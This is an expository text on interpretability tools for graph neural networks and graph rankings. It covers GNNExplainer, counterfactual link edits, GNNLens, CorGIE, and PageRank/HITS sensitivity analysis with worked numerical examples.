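If an analyst tries ten values for each of ten numeric features, one feature at a time, a single row of a table needs 100 runs of the model. A graph allows far more edits. In the Facebook network, the analyst can remove any of 734 people, or add or delete the link between any of 734 × 733 / 2 = 269,011 pairs of people. Changing two links at once gives about 36 billion combinations.

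Xie and colleagues needed 25 minutes and 30 seconds to compute the effects of the 734 node removals, or about two seconds each. At that rate, testing every change to a single link would take six and a half days, and testing every pair of such changes would take roughly 2,400 years. If nodes can also be added, the number of possible edits is infinite. Graph-mining experts who reviewed the tool noted that it only let users remove nodes, but they accepted that there are far more possible edits of other kinds. Xie and colleagues suggest limiting the number of changes.

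Some questions need a smaller search. To explain one prediction by a two-layer GNN, for example, an analyst can ignore edits too far away to affect it. This saves a lot of work in a sparse graph but less in the Facebook network, where even a few steps can reach many people. In most cases a program has to choose which edits to try, and the analyst needs to know how it chooses because it may skip an important one.

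Changing a graph can also produce impossible cases. Chemists can represent a molecule as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Deleting one atom may leave a structure that could not exist.

### Positions in a ranking

Rankings cause difficulties even when there are no links and the model scores each item separately. An item's position is

rank(i) = 1 + (the number of items with a higher score than i)

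so it depends on every other item's score. Take the three flats with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The third flat's score can rise to 0.69 without any change in the order. A further rise of 0.02 moves it to second place. An explanation of the score would give most of the credit to the first rise, while an explanation of the position would give all of it to the second.

Tiny differences in score can therefore matter a great deal or not at all. In an example Wang and colleagues describe from FairRankVis, a tool for comparing rankings, ten nodes have scores between 0.123 and 0.124, but an ordinary list would still spread them over ten positions.

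An item can rise in a ranking only if others fall. If only one score changes and that item climbs five places, five others each drop by one, so the changes in position always add up to zero. Removing an item, however, moves everything below it up one place unless other scores change as well. Some of the 644 people in the Facebook network may have moved only because someone above them was removed.

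Counterfactual advice is also less reliable for rankings. Suppose a housing site tells the owners of the flats in 11th and 12th place how far to cut the rent to overtake the 10th. If both follow the advice and neither passes the 9th, only one of them reaches the top ten. By contrast, when a lender approves everyone above a fixed threshold, a refused borrower who raises their income to the required level is approved regardless of what other applicants do.

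### Treating nodes and items as vectors

Analysts can turn graphs and rankings into vectors, so one could argue that they don't need new tools. For a ranking, the item's score serves as an ordinary numeric output. For a graph, an algorithm computes an embedding, a list of numbers for each node that summarises its place in the graph and sometimes its features. Each node then becomes a row in a table, and existing tools can plot the rows, group them and search for similar ones.

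This works well for many questions. A confusion matrix for a GNN that classifies nodes needs only the true and predicted classes, and a comparison of error rates between groups needs only those classes and the group labels. An analyst can also do some what-if analysis by connecting the What-If Tool to a function that holds the graph fixed, inserts the edited features of one node and runs the GNN again, and the resulting score would be exact.

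Links are harder to fit into this scheme. The analyst could add a yes-or-no column for each possible neighbour, but the Facebook network would need 733 of them per person. The analyst would also have to edit two rows consistently to change a link, because the tool would treat the rows as unrelated.

Embeddings avoid the extra columns, but people can rarely interpret their numbers. Raising the 17th number in a node's embedding does not correspond to any identifiable change in the graph, and there may be no graph that would produce the new list. Embeddings also depend on the algorithm used. EmbeddingVis, a tool described by Wang and colleagues, shows embeddings of the same nodes side by side. In one example, two algorithms, DeepWalk and Node2vec, split a selected set of nodes into two groups, while a third, Struc2vec, scattered them. An analyst who saw only one of these charts could mistake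 a property of the algorithm for a property of the graph.

Tools for tables carry over better to scores than to embeddings. If a model scores each item separately, such a tool correctly shows how editing an item changes its score. However, the analyst has to compare that score with all the others to find the item's new position, and the tool does not show which items have dropped.

In the averaging example, the node whose neighbours have values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 and another whose neighbours have 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 both average 0.575 if their own value is 0.4. Removing one of the first node's 0.9 neighbours changes its class. Removing any single neighbour of the second node does not, because its average stays at or above 0.533. A tool that receives only each node's average cannot detect this difference.

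## How can an analyst find out why a graph neural network made a prediction?

In the averaging example, the node with a value of 0.4 and neighbours of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 is in class 1 because the average, 0.575, is above the cut-off of 0.5. One kind of explanation is a set of links that would produce class 1 without the others. The link to one 0.7 neighbour is enough, since (0.4 + 0.7)/2 = 0.55. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest set of links whose removal changes the class. Here it contains the links to both 0.7 neighbours, and removing them lowers the average to 0.45. Both explanations are correct, but they contain different links, and an analyst who confuses them will misread the output of most tools for graph neural networks (GNNs).

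### GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, begin with the neighbourhood that can affect a node. Within it, they look for the selection S of links and features that shares the most information with the prediction Y:

maximise I(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The trained model is fixed, so H(Y) is constant, and the best selection is the one that leaves the least uncertainty about the model's output. Trying every subgraph is impractical because even 30 links have more than a billion subsets. GNNExplainer therefore gives each link a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually improves these weights.

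1. Record the predicted class y and keep the model's own parameters fixed.
2. Give each link in the neighbourhood an adjustable number Mᵢⱼ, and convert it into a weight σ(Mᵢⱼ) between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply each link by its weight and run the model, so that a link with a low weight carries a weak message.
4. Calculate the loss, L(M) = −log p(y | A ⊙ σ(M), X) + α Σ σ(Mᵢⱼ) + β Σ H(σ(Mᵢⱼ)). Here A is the table of links, X holds the features, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries.
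5. Change M slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat from step 3.
6. Discard the links with low weights and show the rest.

The log-probability term is small when the model still gives class y a high probability. The sum of the weights penalises large explanations, and the entropy term pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The analyst chooses α and β, and this choice affects the explanation. Suppose the average in the example is also the model's probability for class 1. This probability is 0.4 with no neighbours, 0.55 with one 0.7 neighbour and 0.6 with both. The best explanation has one link if the penalty is 0.2 per link, and two if it is 0.05. In the one-link case, a link to either 0.7 neighbour works equally well.

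A second mask, F, covers the features. GNNExplainer replaces masked features with values Z drawn at random from the data, rather than with zero, because zero can be a meaningful value. The resulting features are X = Z + (X_S − Z) ⊙ F, where X_S holds the original values.

Ying and colleagues call the method model-agnostic because it works with any network that passes messages. But step 5 needs gradients from inside the network, so unlike LIME, the method can't explain a model that an analyst can only query.

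Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on artificial graphs in which they knew what determined the labels. To make one of these, BA-Shapes, they attached 80 five-node "houses" to a random network of 300 nodes. The model had to predict whether a node was at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside one, so a good explanation should select the links of the house. GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate on average than the alternatives, which used gradients or the model's attention weights, and up to 43.0% more accurate on a graph with planted grids. Its task was somewhat easier because Ying and colleagues set the size of each explanation to the true size of the planted shape. On real molecules that cause mutations, GNNExplainer picked out carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists already knew to be associated with mutation.

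### Counterfactuals that delete or add links

Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, also learn a mask over the links, but they look for one that changes the prediction. Their loss is

L = L_pred + β × (number of links removed)

While the model still predicts the original class y, L_pred equals log p(y), so lowering the loss makes that class less likely. Once the class changes, L_pred is zero and only the number of removed links affects the loss. The program rounds every weight to 0 or 1 before it runs the model, so each link is either kept or removed. It runs for 500 rounds and keeps the smallest set of deletions that changed the predicted class. The analyst doesn't have to choose the size of the explanation in advance.

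Lucic and colleagues used the same kind of artificial graphs to compare this search with deleting the links that GNNExplainer had selected.

| Graph | Predictions unchanged after deleting GNNExplainer's top link | Unchanged after deleting as many links as the planted shape has | Unchanged after CF-GNNExplainer's search | Links CF-GNNExplainer deleted, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with rings | 65% | 55% | 21% | 2.1 |
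| Tree with grids | 69% | 35% | 7% | 1.5 |
| BA-Shapes | 90% | 82% | 39% | 2.4 |

As Lucic and colleagues acknowledge, GNNExplainer was not designed for this task. The links it highlights may be enough to produce the prediction even if other links would also produce it. Users still should not assume that a prediction depends on the highlighted links, because in BA-Shapes that would have been wrong for nine out of ten top links.

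CF-GNNExplainer also failed to find a counterfactual for 39% of the nodes in BA-Shapes. Deleting all of a node's own links failed for only 21%, but it removed 10.6 links on average. Sometimes no deletion can change the prediction. If a node has a value of 0.6 and its only neighbour has 0.7, the average is 0.65 with the link and 0.6 without it, so the node stays in class 1. Adding a link to a node with a value of 0.1 would lower the average to 0.467 and change the class.

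Newer methods can add links. *ATEX-CF* (2026) combines added and deleted links, drawing on techniques for attacking GNNs, and argues that additions help most where deletions fail. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) describes XPlore, which can also change node features and uses the model's gradients to search for the closest graph with a different prediction. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) argues for additions in networks of drug interactions, where deletion alone can only return part of the existing graph.

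Allowing links to be added makes the search much larger. A paper with four links in a citation graph of 2,700 papers has four links to delete and almost 2,700 to add. Some methods restrict which links can be added. One of them, C2Explainer, only adds links from a larger graph fixed in advance, according to *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026). Adding links also makes it harder to tell explaining a model from attacking it. Lucic and colleagues distinguish the two by whether a small change is made to fool the model or to understand it. The same edit could serve either purpose, so the analyst still has to judge whether the new link is plausible.

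### GNNLens and the sources of error

Explaining hundreds of wrong predictions one at a time is a slow way to find out what they have in common. Jin and colleagues designed GNNLens to help developers find these patterns. It compares the GNN with two other models trained for the same task, one given only the nodes' features and the other only the links. It also calculates several measures for each node. These let an analyst separate three possible causes of an error.

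| Possible cause | Signs in GNNLens |
|---|---|
| Misleading features | The training nodes with the most similar features belong to the wrong class, and the features-only model makes the same mistake. |
| Misleading neighbours | Few neighbours share the node's true class, and the links-only model makes the same mistake. |
| Lack of suitable training labels nearby | The nearest training nodes are many links away or belong to other classes. |

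GNNLens has five linked views. The analyst chooses the dataset and models in the control panel. The parallel sets view draws bands between categories, for example from "wrong" to each true class, and a band's width shows how many nodes it contains. Clicking a band sends its nodes to the projection view, which arranges them on four maps according to the models' predictions, the neighbours' classes, the nearest training nodes and the training nodes with similar features. The graph view shows the links around a node, and the feature matrix compares its features with those of similar training nodes. The analyst can also load a subgraph from GNNExplainer into the graph view.

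In one case, a GNN researcher examined a model that sorts 7,650 photography products into eight classes, using links between products that customers bought together. The model misclassified 677 of them, and class 7 had the highest error rate. The researcher first suspected a shortage of training examples, but class 0 also had few, and the model classified it well. The two classes differed in their nearest training products, which were mostly of the same class for 355 of the 369 products in class 0 but not for 264 of the 331 in class 7. The researcher proposed giving errors on class 7 more weight during training. That would test the diagnosis directly, but the case does not include that test.

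In the other case, a developer examined a model that classifies 2,810 scientific papers. The developer selected errors for which the nearest training papers matched the dataset's label but the papers with the most similar words did not. One was "Equivalence of Linear Boltzmann Chains and Hidden Markov Models", which the dataset labelled "Neural Networks" and the model classified as "Probabilistic Methods". After reading the paper, the developer decided that the model was right and the label wrong. Neither GNNExplainer nor a counterfactual search would have revealed this, because both explain the prediction without checking the label.

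The researcher and the developer both co-authored the GNNLens paper. Jin and colleagues also interviewed 12 outside experts, who watched a demonstration and then followed the same steps. On a five-point scale, the experts rated GNNLens 4.25 for identifying error patterns, 3.92 for analysing their causes and 3.67 for ease of use. They found the symbols in the projection view hard to learn. The study did not measure whether the experts' diagnoses were correct.

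### CorGIE and the embedding

A GNN computes an embedding for each node and bases its predictions on it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Graph Neural Networks with CorGIE*, check whether groups in the embedding match groups in the original graph. CorGIE measures the distance between two nodes in three ways: by their embeddings, by their features and by their neighbours. The neighbour distance is

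d(a, b) = 1 − |N(a) ∩ N(b)| / |N(a) ∪ N(b)|

where N(a) is the set of nodes within a few links of a. If two papers have four neighbours each and share three, the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

In CorGIE, the analyst selects a cluster on a map of the embedding. The tool draws those nodes in a box on the left, their direct neighbours in a box beside it, and nodes two and three links away in further boxes to the right. This layout follows the way messages travel through the network. CorGIE also charts the selected nodes' features. If the nodes share neighbours or features, that is a plausible reason why the network grouped them. The analyst can also look for pairs that are close in the graph but far apart in the embedding. Liu and colleagues found such a pair in Cora, a standard graph of scientific papers. The two papers shared many neighbours two links away but only one direct neighbour, and the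 model had misclassified one of the papers.

Liu and colleagues also used CorGIE on a film recommender. It had suggested *The Return of the King* to a user who had seen two other films, but few people had watched both *The Return of the King* and either of those films. The neighbour distance between the user and the film was 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. For another user, who had seen *Inception* and *The Dark Knight*, the distance to the same film was 0.72 and the overlap in viewers was large. Liu and colleagues found many more suggestions like the first and concluded that the model was not good enough.

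Five GNN researchers tried CorGIE for about 30 minutes each after a 40-minute introduction. One of them had worked with Cora for years, and used CorGIE to look for the first time at misclassified papers on the border between classes. The direct neighbours of these papers mostly belonged to the class the model had predicted. The researcher inferred that further training would not help, but did not test this.

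A match between groups is only a correlation. Papers that cite the same work often use the same words, so a cluster in the embedding may match both the links and the features. CorGIE can't show which of the two the network relied on, so an analyst has to change one of them to find out.

### Explanations of whole classes, drugs and arithmetic

*GNNAnatomy* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model tells whole classes of graphs apart. Earlier methods of this kind generate an artificial graph that makes the model as confident as possible. Lu, Li and colleagues consider such a graph unrepresentative of real graphs about which the model is less sure. They describe each real graph by the frequencies of 29 small patterns of three to five nodes, such as triangles and chains. They then train a single-layer surrogate model to reproduce the GNN's probabilities from these frequencies, and the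 pattern that contributes most to a class serves as its explanation. Because one class can contain several kinds of graph, the analyst can select a subset and get a separate explanation for it. The surrogate ignores node features, so it can't explain a prediction that depends on them.

In *Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) criticise designers for choosing an explanation method because it is popular in machine learning. They worked with experts who look for new uses for existing drugs, and chose a method to suit them. According to *molIEreVIS*, the resulting tool, DrugExplorer, explains a prediction with paths through a network of biomedical facts and groups similar paths together. Unlike an unlabelled subgraph, a path from a drug through a protein to a disease resembles a biological argument. This resemblance can mislead, because a subgraph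 that influences a prediction may still get the direction of cause and effect wrong or involve the wrong tissue, as *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility* warns.

GNN101 is a teaching tool for students. It connects each part of a GNN's formula to the numbers it processes, using either a drawing of the graph or a more compact matrix. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GNN 101*, reviewed 17 existing teaching resources and found that only four visualised real data. Their tool shows every step of the network's calculation, but this doesn't identify which of the graph's links mattered to the output.

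### Deleting one link from node 1536

*InteractiveGNNExplainer* combines GNNExplainer with a graph editor. Its main example is node 1536 in Cora, a paper on "Theory" that a two-layer graph convolutional network classified as "Neural Networks". The paper has four neighbours, and the network had also misclassified three of them as "Neural Networks". The analyst suspected that these neighbours were responsible and ran GNNExplainer, which gave three of the links a score of 0.74 and the fourth 0.73.

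The scores were too similar for the analyst to prefer one link over another. The analyst then deleted the link to node 2580, one of the misclassified neighbours, and ran the model again. The prediction changed to "Theory", and the paper moved towards the other theory papers on the map of embeddings. The edit therefore identified a specific link whose removal corrects the prediction, which the mask had not done.

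The deletion did not show that this link was special. Deleting the link to either of the other misclassified neighbours, or to the correctly classified one, might have had the same effect. If the paper was close to the border between the two classes, almost any change could have changed its predicted class. With only four links, the analyst could have settled this by testing all 15 possible combinations of deletions.

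The edit also changed more than one message. A graph convolutional network weights messages by the number of links at each end, and it counts a node's message to itself as a link. Going from four neighbours to three therefore raised the weight of node 1536's own features from 1/5 to 1/4 in each layer and made the messages from its remaining neighbours about 12% stronger. The deletion also cut off papers that could reach node 1536 only through node 2580. The new prediction could be due to the loss of node 2580's features, the greater weight of node 1536's own features, or the loss of more distant papers.

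The four papers may have been misclassified for a common reason, such as similar vocabulary, without any of the errors causing another. *InteractiveGNNExplainer* treats the result as evidence that errors spread from one node to the next, but GNNs of this kind pass on features, not predicted classes. The edit also doesn't repair the model. The citation is real, and deleting it from the data could change the predictions for other papers.

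### The cost of running the model again

After each edit, InteractiveGNNExplainer reruns the model on the whole graph and, if a node is selected, generates a new explanation. Its developers give this as the main reason it would be slow on large graphs. Generating the explanation takes more computation than making the prediction, because the model has to run once for every round of adjustment to the explanation's mask rather than just once.

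The developers plan to update only the part of the graph that an edit affects. In a two-layer graph convolutional network, deleting a link can change predictions only for nodes within two links of either end, so a partial update would give the same result as a full one. This would reduce computation most in a sparse graph.

For small neighbourhoods, testing every deletion can take less computation than a guided search. In the tree with rings that Lucic and colleagues used, the average neighbourhood has 19 links. Testing every deletion of one or two links then takes 19 + 171 = 190 runs, fewer than CF-GNNExplainer's 500 rounds, and is certain to find the smallest counterfactual if one or two deletions are enough. In BA-Shapes, the average neighbourhood has 1,106 links, which gives more than 600,000 pairs, so a guided search is the only practical option.

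Drawing the results takes time too. CorGIE took 4 to 10 seconds to arrange the neighbours of selected nodes in Cora, and up to two minutes in a graph of 10,000 nodes.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful and stable

Planted shapes are a convenient test because the correct answer is known, but they compare the explanation with how researchers made the labels, and the model may have learned something else. It could recognise a house from two of its six links, or from the number of links at each corner. An explainer that accurately reported this shortcut would score lower than one that highlighted the whole house, even though the model didn't use the whole house.

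Measures of fidelity avoid this problem by testing the explanation on the model itself. For a set of links S, an analyst can calculate two changes in the probability of the predicted class:

- necessity: p(y | whole graph) − p(y | graph without S)
- sufficiency: p(y | whole graph) − p(y | S alone)

A good explanation scores high on necessity and near or below zero on sufficiency. In the averaging example, one 0.7 neighbour scores 0.575 − 0.533 = 0.042 for necessity and 0.575 − 0.55 = 0.025 for sufficiency. The pair of 0.7 neighbours scores 0.125 and −0.025, which is better on both. GNNAnatomy uses measures of this kind, and Lu and colleagues point out that most other explanations of whole classes are tested only by the model's confidence. These measures can still mislead, because a graph stripped down to a few links may be unlike anything in the training data, and the probability may fall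 for that reason alone.

Repeated runs on the same prediction should also give similar explanations, but GNNExplainer does not guarantee this. Ying and colleagues derive its loss by assuming convexity, which would rule out separate local minima, but acknowledge that real networks violate this assumption. They report that the method still tends to reach good solutions, but two good solutions can contain different links, as with the two 0.7 neighbours. An analyst can check stability by running the method from several random starting points and measuring how much the selected links overlap. If two runs each select six links, and only three of the nine distinct links appear in both, it would be safer to report those three than either full set.

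Deleting the selected links and running the model again is a useful further check if the analyst compares the result with random deletions of the same number of links. The numbers should match because random deletion can also change a prediction if it removes enough links. In Lucic and colleagues' tests, it changed the prediction for every node, but in BA-Shapes it removed 503 links on average.

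## How much does a graph-based ranking change when one node is removed?

Deleting a node from a ranked graph can change the position of every other node, so an analyst needs to measure the change across the whole list. Even small changes in rank can matter. Xie and colleagues cite an estimate that falling three places can cut a résumé's exposure to employers by 30% or more.

### PageRank and HITS

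PageRank, which became an important part of Google's search ranking, gives a web page a high score if pages with high scores link to it. The scores satisfy

r = cAr + (1 − c)t

Here r lists each node's score. For a link from node j to node i, the entry in A is 1 divided by the number of links leaving j, so each node divides its score equally among the nodes it links to. The list t gives every node the same basic share, 1/n in a graph of n nodes. The damping factor c, usually 0.85, sets the balance between the scores passed along links and this basic share.

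The same scores describe a reader who clicks on links at random. At each step, the reader follows a link from the current page with probability c and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time the reader spends there in the long run. *PageRank Beyond the Web* (2014) describes these scores as the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state. A program finds the scores by starting with equal values and applying the formula repeatedly until they settle. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most c, so 50 rounds reduce it to less than 0.03% of its original size.

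HITS (Hyperlink-Induced Topic Search) gives each node two scores:

- auth(v) = the sum of hub(w) over all nodes w that link to v
- hub(v) = the sum of auth(w) over all nodes w that v links to

A good hub is a page that lists good sources, and a good authority is a source that good hubs list. The program sets every hub and authority score to 1, then updates and rescales the scores until they stop changing.

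PageRank and HITS can disagree even on a graph of four nodes with the links H→X, X→Y, Y→H, Y→Z and Z→H. With c = 0.85, PageRank gives H 0.287, X 0.281, Y 0.277 and Z 0.155. HITS authority scores, normalized to sum to 1, are 0.618 for H, 0.382 for Z, and 0 for X and Y. H and Z share the hub Y and strengthen each other through it in every round. X and Y each depend on a hub that links to nothing else, so their shares shrink towards zero.

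### The sensitivity index

Xie and colleagues measure a node's influence by removing it. Their program works with any method that ranks the nodes of a graph.

1. Rank the full graph.
2. Remove one node and all its links, and rank the remaining nodes.
3. Find how many places each remaining node has moved.
4. Add up these moves, ignoring their direction. The total is the removed node's sensitivity index.
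5. Put the node back and repeat from step 2 with the next one.

In symbols, the index of node v is

s(v) = Σ |p(u) − p′(u)|, summed over all nodes u other than v

where p and p′ are the positions before and after the removal. Xie and colleagues' definition leaves v out of both rankings. If H leaves the four-node graph, only X→Y and Y→Z remain, and PageRank gives the following results.

| Node | Score with H | Position with H left out | Score after removing H | New position |
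|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.281 | 1 | 0.184 | 3 |
| Y | 0.277 | 2 | 0.341 | 2 |
| Z | 0.155 | 3 | 0.474 | 1 |

X falls two places and Z rises two, so the index of H is 4. X had received all of H's outgoing score and now has no incoming links. Z gains because Y no longer splits its score between H and Z. Z now has no outgoing links, so its score is spread evenly over the three nodes, a common convention. The order is the same if Z's score is dropped instead, with X at 0.050, Y at 0.093 and Z at 0.129.

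Removing X or Y instead gives an index of 2. Removing Z leaves the other three nodes in a ring, tied at 0.333, so Z's index depends on how the program breaks ties.

The program also splits the index into places gained and places lost, and splits each of these by group, such as liberal and conservative blogs. Across the whole graph, gains and losses are always equal if there are no ties, because the remaining nodes fill the same positions before and after the removal. The split by direction is therefore informative only within groups, since one group can gain places that another loses.

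Xie and colleagues' pseudocode leaves some doubt about which positions the program compares. The program ranks the full graph once, but the pseudocode does not show whether it then closes the gap left by the removed node. If the gap stays open, X goes from second to third, Y from third to second and Z from fourth to first, and the index of H is 5. The difference is small here, but in a long list with the gap left open, removing a top node would lift hundreds of others by one place and raise its index by hundreds.

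The index also counts a fall from 1st to 3rd the same as a fall from 301st to 303rd. *Rank-Stability and Rank-Similarity of Link-Based Web Ranking Algorithms* (Lempel and Moran, 2004) raises this objection to a similar measure, which counts the pairs of nodes that swap order. Search engine users look only at the top of the list, so they will not notice changes near the bottom.

### Tracing a change through the graph

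The program lists every node with its index, and the analyst selects one to see the effects of its removal in several linked views. A radar chart summarises the effects in eight numbers, such as how many nodes rose and the largest fall. A bar chart plots each node's change against its original position. Two ring charts show each group's share of the top k positions before and after the removal, for a k that the analyst sets.

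Another view, the influence graph, arranges the affected nodes by the number of links on the shortest path from the removed node. Nodes one link away are directly influenced, and all others are indirectly influenced. Xie and colleagues consider nodes with little direct but much indirect influence especially vulnerable to attack, because removing them would change the ranking with little visible effect on their neighbours.

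These distances can be wrong because the published search starts at the removed node and continues only through nodes whose position changed. When H leaves the four-node graph, the search reaches X, which fell, but stops before Y, which kept its position, so it never reaches Z. The view then gives Z an infinite distance, which is meant for nodes that no path reaches, although the path H–X–Y–Z gives a true distance of 3. The change did pass through Y, whose score rose from 0.277 to 0.341. If the program does not close the gap, Y counts as having moved and the search finds Z. Searching the whole original graph first and then hiding the unmoved nodes would give correct distances.

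Analysts can also set constraints. If they specify that none of the top five nodes may fall, the program lists only removals that keep those nodes in place or move them up. Someone trying to manipulate a ranking unnoticed would want such removals, because the top of the ranking is its most visible part.

### Facebook, Reddit and political blogs

In the Facebook example, which uses PageRank, the users with the highest indices were mostly the highest-ranked ones. The notable exception was user 136, who ranked 312th of 734 but had the fourth-highest index. Removing this user moved 644 others, of whom 482 rose and 162 fell. The falls were larger than the rises.

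The large falls, which surprised Xie and colleagues, are partly due to arithmetic. If the program closes the gap left by user 136 before comparing ranks, the total places gained and lost must be equal, so with three times as many users rising as falling, the average fall must be three times the average rise. If it does not close the gap, each of the 422 users below user 136 automatically gains a place, which could account for many of the 482 rises.

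The influence graph shows that most of the users with large falls were directly linked to user 136, so they lost a source of score. The removal did not noticeably favour either gender. The views do not show why user 136 had so much more influence than other users of similar rank. Comparing user 136 with the users ranked 311th and 313th would have been a useful next step.

The Reddit example uses PageRank on 464 of the site's communities, linked when a comment in one refers to another. Removing r/CalgaryFlames, an ice hockey community in 22nd place, changed the rank of 426 others. Of these, 395 rose by at most 8 places and 31 fell, one of them by 81. The share of sports communities in the top 50 rose from 48% to 52%, even though the removed community was one of them.

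The third example uses HITS on 397 political blogs from before the 2004 US presidential election. Xie and colleagues acted as an attacker trying to shift the ranking without attracting attention. They protected the top five blogs and looked for an influential blog that was not prominent. They chose liberaloasis.com, which was outside the top ten. Removing it changed the ranks of 368 blogs, of which 232 rose by up to 16 places and 136 fell by up to 30. Conservative blogs tended to rise and liberal ones to fall, and the liberal share of the top 100 dropped from 82% to 77%.

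This example shows that removing one node can shift a ranking towards one side while the top five keep their places or rise, but not how unusual a shift of five percentage points is. Liberal blogs held most of the top 100, so removing almost any well-connected liberal blog might help the conservative ones. If liberaloasis.com was in the top 100, its own removal accounts for one of the five lost places. The program had already ranked the blogs after every possible removal, so an analyst could compare the 77% with the share after each other removal.

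### The cost of removing every node

The preparation time grows in proportion to n²m, where n is the number of nodes and m the number of links. It took about 2.5 minutes for the Reddit data, 3 minutes for the blogs and 25.5 minutes for Facebook. At that rate, a network with ten times as many people and links as the Facebook sample would take about 18 days.

Part of the delay comes from the software. Finding PageRank scores for 734 nodes means solving 734 linear equations, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. The removals are independent, so several processors could share them. Xie and colleagues mention parallel computing as future work, but it would not be enough for a graph with millions of nodes, where even one run per node is too many.

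To save time, Xie and colleagues used only part of each dataset. From the blog data, they dropped every node with fewer than 30 links. They acknowledge that the rankings and indices may differ from those of the full data. Nodes with few links can matter in this kind of analysis because each passes its whole score to only a few others.

The restriction to removing nodes is a practical weakness, because creating a new account or website is often the easier way to manipulate a ranking. Four graph-mining experts, one of them a collaborator on the project, reviewed the program in a group interview of about 90 minutes. They watched a demonstration of the three examples and then explored the results themselves. They found the program practical, but one warned that the influence graph would become crowded for large graphs. The review did not test whether people could find influential nodes faster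 or more accurately with the program than without it.

### AURORA: estimating the effect from a derivative

*AURORA* (Kang, Xia and colleagues, 2018) avoids most of this work by calculating how the ranking responds to a very small change in each link. It summarises the scores as the sum of their squares, f(r) = Σ rᵢ². The influence of the link from j to i is the derivative of f with respect to the link's weight, Aᵢⱼ. The derivation has three steps.

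1. Differentiate both sides of r = cAr + (1 − c)t. The second term does not depend on A, so ∂r/∂Aᵢⱼ = c rⱼ eᵢ + cA ∂r/∂Aᵢⱼ, where eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere.
2. Move the last term to the left and solve. This gives ∂r/∂Aᵢⱼ = c rⱼ Q eᵢ, where Q = (I − cA)⁻¹ and I is the identity matrix.
3. The derivative of f with respect to r is 2r, so by the chain rule ∂f/∂Aᵢⱼ = 2c rⱼ uᵢ, where u = Qᵀr.

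The matrix Q equals I + cA + c²A² + …, so it adds up the effects of a change after no links, one link, two links and so on. The influence of a link is therefore 2c times the product of rⱼ, the score that node j can pass on, and uᵢ, which measures how much extra score at node i would matter once it had spread through the graph.

This takes little computation because the program never has to calculate Q. The list u satisfies u = r + cAᵀu, which has the same form as the PageRank formula, except that scores move backwards along the links. Two PageRank-type calculations, one for r and one for u, therefore give the influence of every link. For the Facebook sample, they would replace 734 separate runs for the nodes, or 74,254 for the links. A node's influence is the sum of the influences of its incoming and outgoing links.

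AURORA finds a set of k influential links or nodes by removing the most influential one, recalculating influence, and repeating. Its running time is proportional to mk, where m is the number of links in the graph. Kang and colleagues tested it on a Slovak social network with 1.6 million users and 30.6 million links, and found that the running time grew linearly.

They also compared AURORA's choices with those from an exhaustive search on three small graphs of 34, 62 and 77 nodes. AURORA's choices changed f almost as much as the best possible ones. They could not extend the comparison much further because finding the best set of five elements in the 77-node graph would have taken over a day.

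In US air traffic data, AURORA identified Atlanta, Los Angeles, Chicago O'Hare, Dallas/Fort Worth, Denver, Las Vegas and Charlotte as the seven most influential airports. The seven with the highest PageRank scores were the same, except that San Francisco replaced Charlotte. Kang and colleagues explain that Charlotte connects many regional airports, while Los Angeles and San Jose could take over many of San Francisco's connections. This is plausible, but in this example the analysis changed only one name in the PageRank list.

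### When the derivative misjudges a removal

A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change in a link's weight, whereas removing the link reduces the weight to zero. In the four-node graph, the derivative for H→X predicts that removing the link would lower X's score by 0.565, which is impossible because X's score is only 0.281. If H's outgoing score disappears with the link, X's score falls by 0.244, leaving only its basic share of 0.0375.

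The estimate is too large because score that H passes to X returns to H. X passes it to Y, which returns it to H both directly and through Z. As the link from H to X weakens, H receives less score and has less to pass on, so each further reduction in the weight has a smaller effect. For a single link whose weight disappears in this way, the exact change in the scores is the derivative's estimate divided by 1 + cAᵢⱼQⱼᵢ, where Qⱼᵢ measures how much of the score at i returns to j. The divisor is 2.3 for H→X. If no path leads back from i to j, the divisor is 1 and the estimate of the scores is exact.

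PageRank's division of scores causes a more serious error. When Y loses its link to Z, the score that went to Z goes to H instead, so one edit changes two entries in A, but the AURORA formula treats the entries as independent. In *Graph Ranking Auditing*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2021) derive a formula that corrects this. For the four-node graph, the original formula gives Y→H an influence of 0.84 and Y→Z an influence of 0.79. The corrected values are 0.013 and −0.013, because strengthening one link now weakens the other.

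The corrected derivative fails completely for a node with only one outgoing link. H sends its whole score to X whether the link has a weight of 1, 2 or 0.01, so the derivative is zero, and an analyst who relied on it would put this link at the bottom of the list. But deleting the link leaves H with nowhere to send its score, and if the program then spreads that score evenly, X drops from second place to last.

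Negative values also remove a guarantee. Kang and colleagues proved that AURORA's selection has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the influence of the best possible selection. Wang, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the proof requires every derivative to be zero or positive, which is not true once the formula divides scores. Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to the sum of the derivatives, not to the change in the ranking after nodes are actually removed.

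Finally, f depends on scores, not positions. In the four-node graph, the AURORA formula gives Y the greatest influence, at 2.47, followed by H at 2.18. Yet removing H moves the other nodes by four places in total, while removing Y moves them by only two. For a large graph, a sensible compromise would be to use derivatives to choose a few hundred candidates, then remove each in turn. The shortlist could still miss a node like user 136, because a link's influence is proportional to the score of the node it leaves.

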